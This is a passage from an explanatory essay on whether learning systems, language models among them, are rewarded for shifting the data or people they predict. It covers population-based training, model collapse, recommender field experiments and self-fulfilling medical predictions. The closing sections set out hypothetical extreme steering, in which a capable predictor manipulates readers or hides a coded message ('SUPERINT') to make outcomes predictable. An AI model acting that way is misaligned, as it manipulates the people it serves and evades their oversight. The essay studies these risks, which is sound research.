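In the simulated news service, context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce drift under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think the method does not suit this environment because the copies diverge. All of them start with the same users, but after a while, swapping moves a recommender that has adapted to one audience to another with different tastes.

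The failure matters partly because the news service resembles a real product more closely than the unit tests do. A company would face this problem from the start, because its audiences in different cities differ before any recommender influences them. The failure also makes it less clear what caused the extra drift. If PBT increased drift by rewarding recommenders for their own influence, swapping should have reduced it by sending the benefits to other recommenders. Either the swapping did not break the link between influence and reward, or part of the extra drift had another cause, such as the faster spread of accurate recommenders.

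### Outer loops in everyday engineering

Most companies have an outer loop even without PBT. Engineers try several learning rates and keep the one that gives the best results. They save copies of a model at different stages of training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. They test new versions on live users and drop those that perform worse. The forum post *AI mistake seeding* suggests that AI research and engineering as a whole may work as a kind of evolutionary outer loop, but it offers no evidence that this has produced non-myopic behaviour.

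Whether such a loop rewards a shift depends on the data engineers use to compare checkpoints. If they choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on a dataset collected before any candidate existed, no candidate can have made that dataset easier to predict. A live test can reward a shift, because each version may have changed the users it is tested on.

Suppose a company tests two page layouts for 100 days with the same predictor, on readers like the one in the second section. One layout puts the topic the predictor ranks highest at the top, and the other chooses the top story by tossing a coin. The predictor is equally accurate under both at the start, but by day 100 it is right 84% of the time under the first layout and slightly more than half the time under the second. If the company keeps the layout with the better final accuracy, it selects the one that changed its readers, although the predictor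 was never trained to change them.

If each user stays with one version for months during the live test, that version gets the benefit of any change it causes. But if the company assigns users to a random version on every visit, much of the benefit goes to the other versions, as in context swapping.

Some outer loops choose between learners automatically. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) describes a selector that picks among several learners during training based on the rewards they obtain, and can switch learners when conditions change. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where designers usually want learners to influence their environment. If engineers used the same method to choose between predictors by their live accuracy, the selector could not distinguish a predictor that had improved from one whose audience had become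 easier to predict.

Most everyday loops apply much less selection pressure than PBT did in the unit tests. A company that picks the best of eight versions once a month makes a choice of at most three bits, whereas PBT with T = 1 makes many replacements after every training step. Tuning a learning rate also affects behaviour only indirectly, while PBT copies the parameters that produce the shift. Cost limits how often engineers use stronger methods. *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (2026) estimates that evolutionary and population-based outer loops commonly cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as the training they control.

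The news simulation is closer to ordinary practice, since its outer loop only copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders. But it did so every ten steps, and every recommendation was certain to affect its user. A real company would choose between fewer versions, less often, and its users would respond less reliably. The experiments show that selecting models by their results can reward a distribution shift that gradient descent does not. They do not show how many rounds of ordinary tuning, or how much influence over users, this would take on a real platform.

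## Does any of this happen in language models?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write an answer, it draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and uses the extended text to predict the next one. A model that favored tokens with predictable continuations would therefore make the rest of its answer easier to predict. But language models are trained mostly on text they did not write.

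### Pretraining on a fixed text collection

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of existing text. Whatever it predicts, the actual token becomes part of the context for the next prediction. Suppose a story contains the sentence "She opened the door and saw a heron", and the model predicted "man" after "saw a". Its next prediction is still for what follows "heron". Favouring a word because its continuation is easier to predict cannot put that word into the story, so it only raises the loss.

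*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes this training goal as consequence-blind, because the training text does not depend on the model's outputs. In the concert example's terms, the response function is flat, so an honest prediction scores best. The essay distinguishes consequence-blindness from two other properties that people call myopia: not thinking ahead, and not devoting computation to later tokens.

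Pretraining rewards a model for anticipating later text when doing so improves its current prediction. For example, a model has to anticipate the following word to choose between "a" and "an". A commenter on *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* (Murphy and a colleague, 2022) tested this on GPT-3, an early large language model. When the prompt described an orange predator from India, the model favored "a", as in "a tiger". When it described an orange ape from Indonesia, the model split 55 to 45 between the two articles, perhaps because many people write "a orangutan".

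Pretraining also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which each position can use internal results computed at earlier positions. Training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the loss on later tokens as well as on the next one. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, even though the next token is probably "is". If the model's capacity is limited, this work can make its prediction of the next token less accurate.

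Steering, which here means favouring a token because the text after it would be easier to predict, gets no such reward.

### Oesterheld's three-part model

Caspar Oesterheld, whose work on scoring rules appears in the third section, illustrates the difference with a toy model in a comment on the essay. The task is to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. The model has three parts:

- f turns x into an internal representation, y.
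- g₁ predicts z₁ from y.
- g₂ predicts z₂ from y and the true z₁.

Training adjusts g₁ only to reduce the loss on z₁. g₁ can learn to compute z₂ in advance if that helps it predict z₁, but training doesn't reward it for making z₂ easier for g₂ to predict. Suppose x is 10, z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. If g₂ were too small to compute 89 by itself, g₁ could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which includes the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Then g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. But g₂ receives the true 55 instead of g₁'s output, and the extra digits increase g₁'s loss.

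The shared part, f, is different because training adjusts it for both losses. If y is too small to hold everything useful, training may reduce accuracy on z₁ to improve it more on z₂. The same trade can occur in transformers when some of their computation is used for later tokens.

Neither part gains from steering. Suppose z₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, z₂ is always 0, and after a 1 it is equally likely to be any of eight values. Accurate predictions have an expected loss of 1 bit on z₁ and 1.5 bits on z₂. If g₁ instead gives 0 a probability of 90%, its loss rises to 1.74 bits. The loss on z₂ stays at 1.5 bits because half of the training examples still contain a 1. If the model were writing the sequence itself, the same change would cut total uncertainty from 2.5 bits to 0.77, but this reduction never occurs in pretraining.

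For f, this depends on g₂ receiving the true z₁. Oesterheld notes that if g₂ received g₁'s predictions during training instead, and gradients flowed back through them, training would push f to shape g₁'s output in ways that lower g₂'s loss. A stop-gradient would remove that pressure.

### How much computation goes to later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much a transformer prepares for later tokens. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model, normally, and a second copy with a stop-gradient that prevented later losses from adjusting earlier computations. The second copy could still use the results of earlier computations, but training never shaped them for that purpose.

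The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the restricted one 3.40, while a model that could not look up earlier positions reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of looking back therefore came from results that the model had computed at earlier positions anyway, because they were useful for its predictions there. Wu and colleagues call these results "breadcrumbs" and call deliberate preparation for later tokens "pre-caching".

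Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments with the same pattern but gives no figures. Today's leading models are much larger, so they may well pre-cache more than GPT-2 did. That would still not be steering, because pre-caching changes what the model computes about a text without changing which text it has to predict.

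A commenter on Murphy and colleagues' post points out that a perfect predictor would face no trade-off between loss on the next token and loss on the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the true next-token probabilities minimise both losses. The trade-off arises only because a model's capacity is limited.

### Training on text that models wrote

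The argument for consequence-blindness assumes that the training text does not depend on the model, which is becoming less true. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites research showing that much of the public web is machine-translated. In documented cases, models also generated more than 98% of the data developers used for alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

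Models influence human writing too. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AI assistance changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions.

Even so, a model cannot change its training data during a single pretraining run, because that text is already fixed, even if an earlier model wrote it. The feedback occurs across models, when one model's text is used to train later ones, as in the repeated retraining described in the fourth section. The reason for retracting the AI lab camera argument also applies here. Model-written text can shift the distribution even if training never rewarded any model for causing the shift.

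### Losing diversity by chance

The distribution can shift even if every model copies its data as faithfully as possible. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. In each round, engineers draw 100 samples from the model and refit it to them. If 74 of the samples happen to be A, the new model gives A 74% of the time. The next round starts from 74%, and the share has no tendency to return to 70%.

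The expected share of A stays at 70%, because samples are as likely to err in one direction as the other on average. But the expected variety falls. If p is the share of A and n the number of samples, one round leaves the expected value of p unchanged and raises the expected value of p² by p(1 − p)/n. The expected value of p(1 − p) is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n:

E[p(1 − p)] after 100 rounds = 0.21 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.077.

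For an accurate forecast, p(1 − p) is also the expected squared error. The loss has fallen by almost two thirds, although no update took the model's influence into account. In roughly half of such runs, one of the answers has disappeared by round 100. It cannot return, because the model no longer produces any samples of it.

In a single run, the loss would fall and the range of answers would narrow whether the cause was chance or steering by the model. Over many runs, chance alone would leave the average share of A at 70%, whereas steering for a lower squared error would raise it, because 70% is already closer to 100% than to 0%.

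Geneticists call this process neutral drift. In the Wright-Fisher model, each generation of a population is a random sample of the last, so rare gene variants disappear even if they do no harm. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares such a population with language models that train on their own text. Gilestro shows that the match is exact for a learner that copies the observed frequencies.

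In Gilestro's experiments, trained networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of diversity. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Without real data, it went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen generations.

Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a review that found eight definitions of the term. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse. Others require a catastrophic increase, or the loss of rare cases. The example above fits the definitions that concern lost diversity.

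Hardt shows that a model refitted to unlimited samples of its own text doesn't change, so in this idealised setting, finite sampling is the only cause of the drift.

### Keeping real text in the mix

Gilestro also calculates what happens when engineers add m new real samples to the n generated ones in each round and discard the previous round's data. Diversity no longer falls to zero, but settles at this fraction of the real data's diversity:

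m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²).

With 100 generated samples per round, adding one real sample preserves 66% of the diversity, and adding ten preserves 95%. In the example with two answers, p(1 − p) would settle at an average of about 0.14 with one real sample and 0.20 with ten, compared with 0.21 in the real data. When real samples are a small minority, their number matters far more than their share. Ten real samples still preserve about 95% of the diversity when there are 10,000 generated ones, because a larger generated sample also drifts more slowly.

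This result concerns overall diversity. Preserving rare items takes much more real data. An item that appears once in 10,000 real samples has a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000, and it can still be lost afterwards. Trained networks also needed more real data than the formula suggests. The image generator kept all thirty types with about 10% real data, compared with about 5% in a similar simulation of the simple learner.

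Real data also pull a model back towards the real distribution. Hardt proves that, with unlimited samples, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round if 90% of each round's text comes from the latest model and 10% is real. At that rate, the distance halves in about seven rounds. If engineers also keep all the text from earlier rounds, the distance shrinks much more slowly. With the same 10% share of real text in each addition, the distance after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

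Keeping old data has an advantage, though, because chance variations in each new batch matter less as the collection grows. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly estimates a bell-shaped distribution from such a collection. It proves that the model converges to the true distribution for any fixed share of real data above zero, even if engineers cannot tell which data is real. The model still converges if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. However, convergence slows down when more than half of each new batch is generated.

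*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data without adding fresh real data can prevent collapse but cannot improve the model from round to round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a core of human data in every round and limiting the share of synthetic data.

These results come from simple models and small networks, so they don't show how much human text a large language model needs. But they help explain why, as Turgeman and Tirer note, generative models have kept improving even though their developers still use uncurated web data.

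### When users choose the training data

A model that learns from live use trains on text that its users have selected. Wei and colleagues represent this as a loop in which the model offers several outputs, a user picks one, and the developer retrains the model on the chosen outputs. Meanwhile, users' preferences move towards what the model tends to produce.

Without real data, any output with a large enough head start in both the model and users' preferences eventually dominates. With enough real data in each round, the system settles in the same state wherever it started. Apart from the mathematics, the evidence comes from small experiments with image generators and with GPT-2 trained on news articles, and none of it comes from a deployed assistant.

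Suppose users see two outputs at a time and choose A over B 60% of the time when they see one of each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that their preferences stay fixed and each round has unlimited samples. The share of A then grows from p to p + 0.2p(1 − p) each round, so it rises from 70% to 95% in ten rounds. If half of each round's data is real text with 70% A, the share settles at about 74%.

Unlike neutral drift, this shift has a consistent direction, which comes from the users' choices. If each update only fits the model to recorded choices, training does not reward the model for influencing users, and any change in their tastes is a side effect, as on the news page in the second section.

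### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers usually post-train a model to act as an assistant. They may train it on good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or with reinforcement learning on answers it writes itself. With reinforcement learning, the model's own tokens do become its later inputs during training. If a whole answer earns a high score, training reinforces the early tokens that led to it, so those tokens can be reinforced for their effect on later ones.

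This rewards a model for steering its own text, but not necessarily towards text that is easy to predict. The score usually measures something else, such as whether a solution is correct or whether people like the answer. A surprising opening that leads to a correct solution would score higher than a predictable one that leads to a mistake.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied whether post-trained models respond differently to their own text. They measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Across several model families, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

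Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats means near-certainty, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice between almost six tokens. Chat answers and web pages also differ in format, style and subject, so the gap cannot be attributed to authorship alone.

A better comparison used the answers of five post-trained models to the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Each model processed all five sets of answers, and each had its lowest entropy on its own. This rules out the explanation that one model's writing is easier for every model to predict. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

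The pretrained version of Llama, before any post-training, showed no such gap. That test is weaker than it sounds, because this base model was processing answers by its post-trained version, not its own. A test of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, avoided the problem by measuring each checkpoint on its own text:

| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Lower entropy on its own text? |
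|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially no |
| After training on example answers | Yes, but only when the text appears as the assistant's turn |
| After training on preferred answers | Yes, also in the user's turn and without chat formatting |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Yes, with a wider gap |

The first two post-training stages do not require the model to learn from its own fresh outputs. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore conclude that a model can recognise its own text without such training, though they can't fully explain why.

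Part of the explanation may be how surprise affects a model's predictions. They become less certain after tokens that the model gave a low probability, and the model's own text contains few such tokens. The researchers found an internal representation of surprise in Llama, and raising or lowering it changed the entropy of the next prediction in the same direction.

Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic before they start writing. The researchers gave Llama open prompts such as "Think of a food" and sampled 50 answers to each. The post-trained model repeated the same topic far more often than the base model did. When the researchers started the post-trained model's answer with a different topic, the model's entropy was higher than when the same opening followed a prompt that asked for that topic.

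### Recognition is not steering

These results show that a model can recognise its own text and plan an answer, but not that it chooses tokens to lower its later loss. In the comparison of five models, the answers already existed, so the models could not influence them. The lower entropy on a model's own text shows that its predictions are more confident there, but does not show that it made the text predictable for that purpose.

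A model can also have low entropy and high loss, because it can be confident and wrong. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduces entropy but increases log loss. If the tuning had made the model a better predictor, log loss would have fallen.

The way people sample text can also make it more predictable. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled from the base Llama model at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, the model's entropy fell as the text got longer. At the normal temperature, it stayed roughly level. The low temperature filled the text with unsurprising tokens, which made the model's later predictions more certain.

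A test for steering would need to compare tokens that fit the current context equally well but lead to text that is easier or harder to predict. In their post, Murphy and a colleague suggest looking for a rare token that always introduces very predictable text. Suppose that, in the training data, 9,999 of 10,000 uses of "this" are followed by normal English, and one is followed by an odd symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". An accurate model would produce the symbol after "this" about once in 10,000 times. A model that produced it much more often might be steering towards the easily predicted string. Finding such cases would require searching enormous training datasets, and the model's estimate for such a rare token could be wrong for reasons unrelated to steering.

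### Testing language models for consequence-blindness

A model trained on fixed data might still steer after deployment, as the fourth section explained. *Joint Scoring Rules* also raises this possibility. Researchers would therefore like to test the models themselves.

Murphy and a colleague made an early attempt to test this in 2022. They asked models to choose between options A and B with equal probability, where one option contained offensive text and the other was harmless. They tried more than 1,000 prompts and measured only the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Three of four post-trained GPT-3 models shifted probability away from the letter of the offensive option, compared with the base models and with control prompts.

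The models could have learned to avoid a letter that appears beside offensive words, without anticipating anything, because the offensive text was already in the prompt. The researchers realised this after first taking the result as evidence that the models were avoiding text they would otherwise have to write later. They planned a second experiment to compare prompts that required the model to repeat the chosen option in full with prompts that did not. A stronger preference when repetition was required would have been better evidence of looking ahead.

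In 2023 David Krueger proposed testing language models with the unit tests that he and colleagues had built for simple learners, in particular the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self. One option was to explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The other was to fine-tune the model in the game with reinforcement learning that rewards only the current step. Krueger considered fine-tuning more informative, and said he would be extremely cautious with a model that failed the test.

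Some simple Q-learners also cooperated, so cooperation by a language model trained with Q-learning would reveal little about the model. Cooperation would be more surprising under REINFORCE without an outer loop, particularly after enough training to overcome the model's initial tendencies.

A commenter objected that a language model might cooperate because it was imitating a person who plans ahead. Many people in human writing plan ahead, and a model that predicts their behaviour accurately will show the same behaviour without any goal of its own. The commenter saw no reliable way to distinguish imitation from a goal of the model's own, but suggested checking whether the same behaviour appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts.

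Krueger listed imitation as a possible reason for failing the test, and suggested using situations far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language. That would make direct copying less likely, but a model could still carry over a general habit of cooperation from human text. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect for that reason. No one appears to have published results from running these unit tests on a language model.

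## What harm can these shifts do?

Most harms that researchers associate with auto-induced shifts can arise as side effects of ordinary training. Only extreme steering by a very capable predictor depends on training that rewards influence, or on a model that has influence as a goal. Field experiments have measured how platforms change their users, but support for the other harms comes mostly from proofs, simulations and hypothetical examples.

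### Accuracy that misleads

On the news page from the second section, the refitted predictor's loss after 100 days is about a third lower than on day 1. A manager would probably conclude that the predictor had improved. Testing the old and new predictors on two groups of readers gives a different picture (losses in bits):

| Predictor | Readers who have never used the page | Readers after 100 days on the page |
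|---|---|---|
| Old (forecasts 55% politics) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| New (forecasts 84% politics) | 1.31 | 0.65 |

On readers the page has not influenced, the new predictor's loss is above 1 bit, which is the loss from predicting even odds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's success into learning and steering, as described in the first section. By that division, the new predictor is about a third of a bit worse on the original population, while the change in the readers reduces its loss by about two thirds of a bit. The whole measured gain therefore comes from the change in the readers.

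To run this test, the company has to keep a random group of readers on a page that ignores the predictor, and collect both groups' clicks over the same weeks. An election would then affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. The test shows why accuracy rose, but it doesn't settle which predictor to use, because 84% is the right forecast for readers the page has already changed.

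A check that requires less work is to compare the predictor with a rule that always forecasts the readers' current average. The two have the same loss throughout, 0.99 bits on day 1 and 0.65 on day 100. This shows that the task became easier, but not why.

In medicine, good accuracy after deployment can hide harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

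Suppose that, with everyone treated, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of 100 with fast-growing ones survive six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast-growing ones do, so 20 more patients die. Researchers often judge such models by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 despite the additional deaths.

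Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model's AUC never falls after doctors start using it, provided that the treatment helps every group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. If doctors previously treated everyone, a higher AUC means that the model harmed some patients, who lost a useful treatment. If they treated no one, it means that some patients gained one. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated all patients alike, that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

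Checking calibration, the match between forecast and observed frequencies, would reveal a problem in this example, because the model forecasts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive. But a model that helps patients also loses its calibration, because it changes their outcomes too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, so it was no use for treatment decisions. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare how patients fare with and without it.

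### People who change

Platforms can redirect attention. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 people over five months, covering about 57,000 searches. The experiment measured performative power, the average change in users' outcomes that a platform could cause by altering its algorithm. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. On searches where Google's page included advertisements or shopping boxes, those elements and a lower position together cut the top result's clicks by 66%. A search engine trained on clicks is therefore trained partly on the effects of its own rankings, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone's interests changed.

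A trial on a Chinese short-video platform found lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a 2022 campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random group of users, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

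The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, but late-night use rose by 14.75% while it ran and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use rose by 2.18% in the campaign week. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group, so the effect on those who received one because of the campaign must have been much larger than these averages. Luo and colleagues think users' reactions to the videos gave the recommender new information about their tastes, which it used to serve them more appealing feeds. If so, the campaign increased late-night viewing by changing the recommender's data.

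Random assignment makes the evidence for the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain because the platform randomised the extra exposure, not the recommender's learning. Over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in recommendations was only 0.6% higher in relative terms for treated users than for the control group, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. Some of that difference could reflect what people watch when they stay up late.

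Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility towards the other party.

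Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. Because the feed also depends on which accounts a user follows, this is a lasting change in the data as well as in the person. It may also explain why researchers working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election. That experiment could not have detected an influence that outlasts the algorithm.

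Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down made participants feel 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and adding such posts made them feel 2.5 points colder. Neither change had a significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent. Making these users more hostile would thus have done little to increase engagement, which suggests that if a recommender trained to maximise engagement did make users more hostile, this would mostly be a side effect.

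Studies of YouTube have mostly found no detectable effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of the site, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the result is weak evidence about years of use. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), acknowledges that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

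Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the influence of YouTube's recommender from users' own choices (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). They concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. When partisan viewers switched to moderate content, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos.

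The field evidence supports large effects on clicks, moderate effects on time spent and small, inconsistent effects on political attitudes. The political experiments measured engagement and opinions, not whether users had become easier to predict, so they don't show that the changes would have lowered prediction loss for a system trained only to minimize it.

There is less evidence that predictors drive people away. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions based on a model shrink some groups' share of the data, in extreme cases to zero. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service behaved this way, but a simulation cannot show how often this happens with real audiences.

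A predictor can also appear to improve because users leave. Suppose half of a site's users have an average loss of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, for an overall average of 0.6. If half of the second group leaves, the average falls to 0.5, although nobody has become easier to predict. The company can detect this by calculating the average using each group's original weight.

### Errors that hide or confirm themselves

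In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

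Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for a simpler method. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not inspect the networks for similar errors, so they never used the networks on patients.

Doctors, rather than a model, had shifted the data here by treating asthma as dangerous. If a hospital had followed the model and sent asthma patients home, more of them would have died, and only then would the next dataset have exposed the error by showing that asthma raises the risk. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the same model is good for health insurers to use. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under current care, while a hospital has to decide what that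 care should be.

Other errors produce data that support them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO (life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that line, so they don't get ECMO and more of them die. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show this, because none of these patients receive it.

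Such a prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where a prediction affects only how the predicted outcome comes about. A patient may have been certain to die anyway, but once doctors withdraw treatment, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or cases where they treated a patient despite a prediction of a poor outcome. These cases correspond to readers who have never used the news page.

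Predictive policing can create a similar loop, because patrols generate some of the records that police use to plan patrols. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Every day, they patrol the district with more recorded offences and record one more there. After 100 days the totals are 111 and 10. The forecast that the next recorded offence would come from the first district was right every day, even though that district has no more crime than the other. Its residents have had all the police attention, and offences in the other district have gone unrecorded.

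If police instead divide patrols in proportion to past records, the first district's expected share stays at 52%. The gap doesn't tend to widen, but nothing corrects it. Real police forces also receive reports from residents, which arrive without a patrol and weaken the loop. Surveying random residents of both districts about crimes against them would expose the error, because their answers wouldn't depend on where police had patrolled. The mechanism can operate without any incentive to steer, as long as the model fits the records it receives. This example doesn't measure how strong the mechanism is in any actual police force.

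### Accurate predictions with bad results

A correct prediction can still cause a bad outcome. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a perverse donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and can give anything up to £2 million. Before handing over the cheque, the donor asks the charity to predict the donation, then pays £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead pays £1 more than the prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2 million.

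In both cases, the donor's original intention does not affect the result. If the range were wider, the accurate prediction would be more extreme. A prediction is accurate if the outcome matches it, however good or bad that outcome is.

One objection is that real people are not like this donor. A small change to the example shows how much depends on that. Let the donor start from £1 million, move towards the prediction by a fraction b of the difference, and then subtract £1. The accurate prediction is now

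£1,000,000 − £1/(1 − b).

It is £999,998 at b = 0.5 and £999,000 at b = 0.999, and reaches zero only at b = 0.999999. The argument therefore works only if donations change by almost a pound for every pound the prediction changes. Armstrong accepts that this is rare, and that in practice a self-confirming prediction is usually close to what would have happened anyway.

He sees two kinds of exception. The first is a situation that is already finely balanced, such as the bank-run example from the fourth section, where forecasts of 10% and 90% both come true. The second is a prediction that suggests a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a profitable company asks a trusted AI for next year's profit and it answers zero. The owner assumes disaster is coming, gives up and closes the company, which makes the prediction correct.

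A critic objected that a simple predictor could not learn to make self-fulfilling predictions from past sequences, because those sequences contain no examples of them. Armstrong replied that people already react slightly to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor could gradually learn which ones are self-fulfilling. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an essay from the same debate, adds that a predictor would not need a detailed model of itself. It might only have learned that its predictions tend to come true.

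The critic is right about a predictor that learns once from data that no forecasts have influenced, but not about one that is retrained. A forecaster that makes predictions for many such donors, and always predicts the same amount as the last donation, will lower its prediction by £1 each time. Its prediction will reach zero after a million donations, even though it never represents its own influence. As in the bank-run example, the bad outcome can happen without any reward for steering.

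### Extreme steering by very capable predictors

A predictor that writes text has many more ways to influence people than one that outputs a single probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The argument is that some of these would make readers' behaviour highly predictable, perhaps by frightening them or persuading them to follow a rigid plan. A predictor that searched for the answer with the lowest resulting loss would choose one of them, even if it left people much worse off.

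Armstrong suggests that even a number could carry such a message. In his example, an AI forecasts a company's profit as £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as positions in the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that profit.

The argument needs five assumptions:

1. People act on the output, and the loss depends on what they do.
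2. Some possible output would make them much more predictable than an honest answer would.
3. The predictor can find that output, even though nobody has tried it before.
4. The predictor selects outputs for their effect on the loss, either because training rewarded this or because the model generalised in that way.
5. Nobody notices and intervenes in time.

The number of possible answers does little to support the second assumption. Nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ are gibberish, and even a huge set of texts might not contain one with a particular effect on people. The small effects on attitudes in the field experiments don't settle the matter either, because those experiments mostly rearranged existing material rather than testing messages written to influence a particular reader.

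Trial and error is unlikely to satisfy the third assumption. In the concert example, a forecaster needed about 50,000 concerts per report to tell apart two numbers with slightly different scores. To find one effective message among so many, a predictor would have to either work out people's reactions from general knowledge or start with mild influence and increase it step by step, as Armstrong fears.

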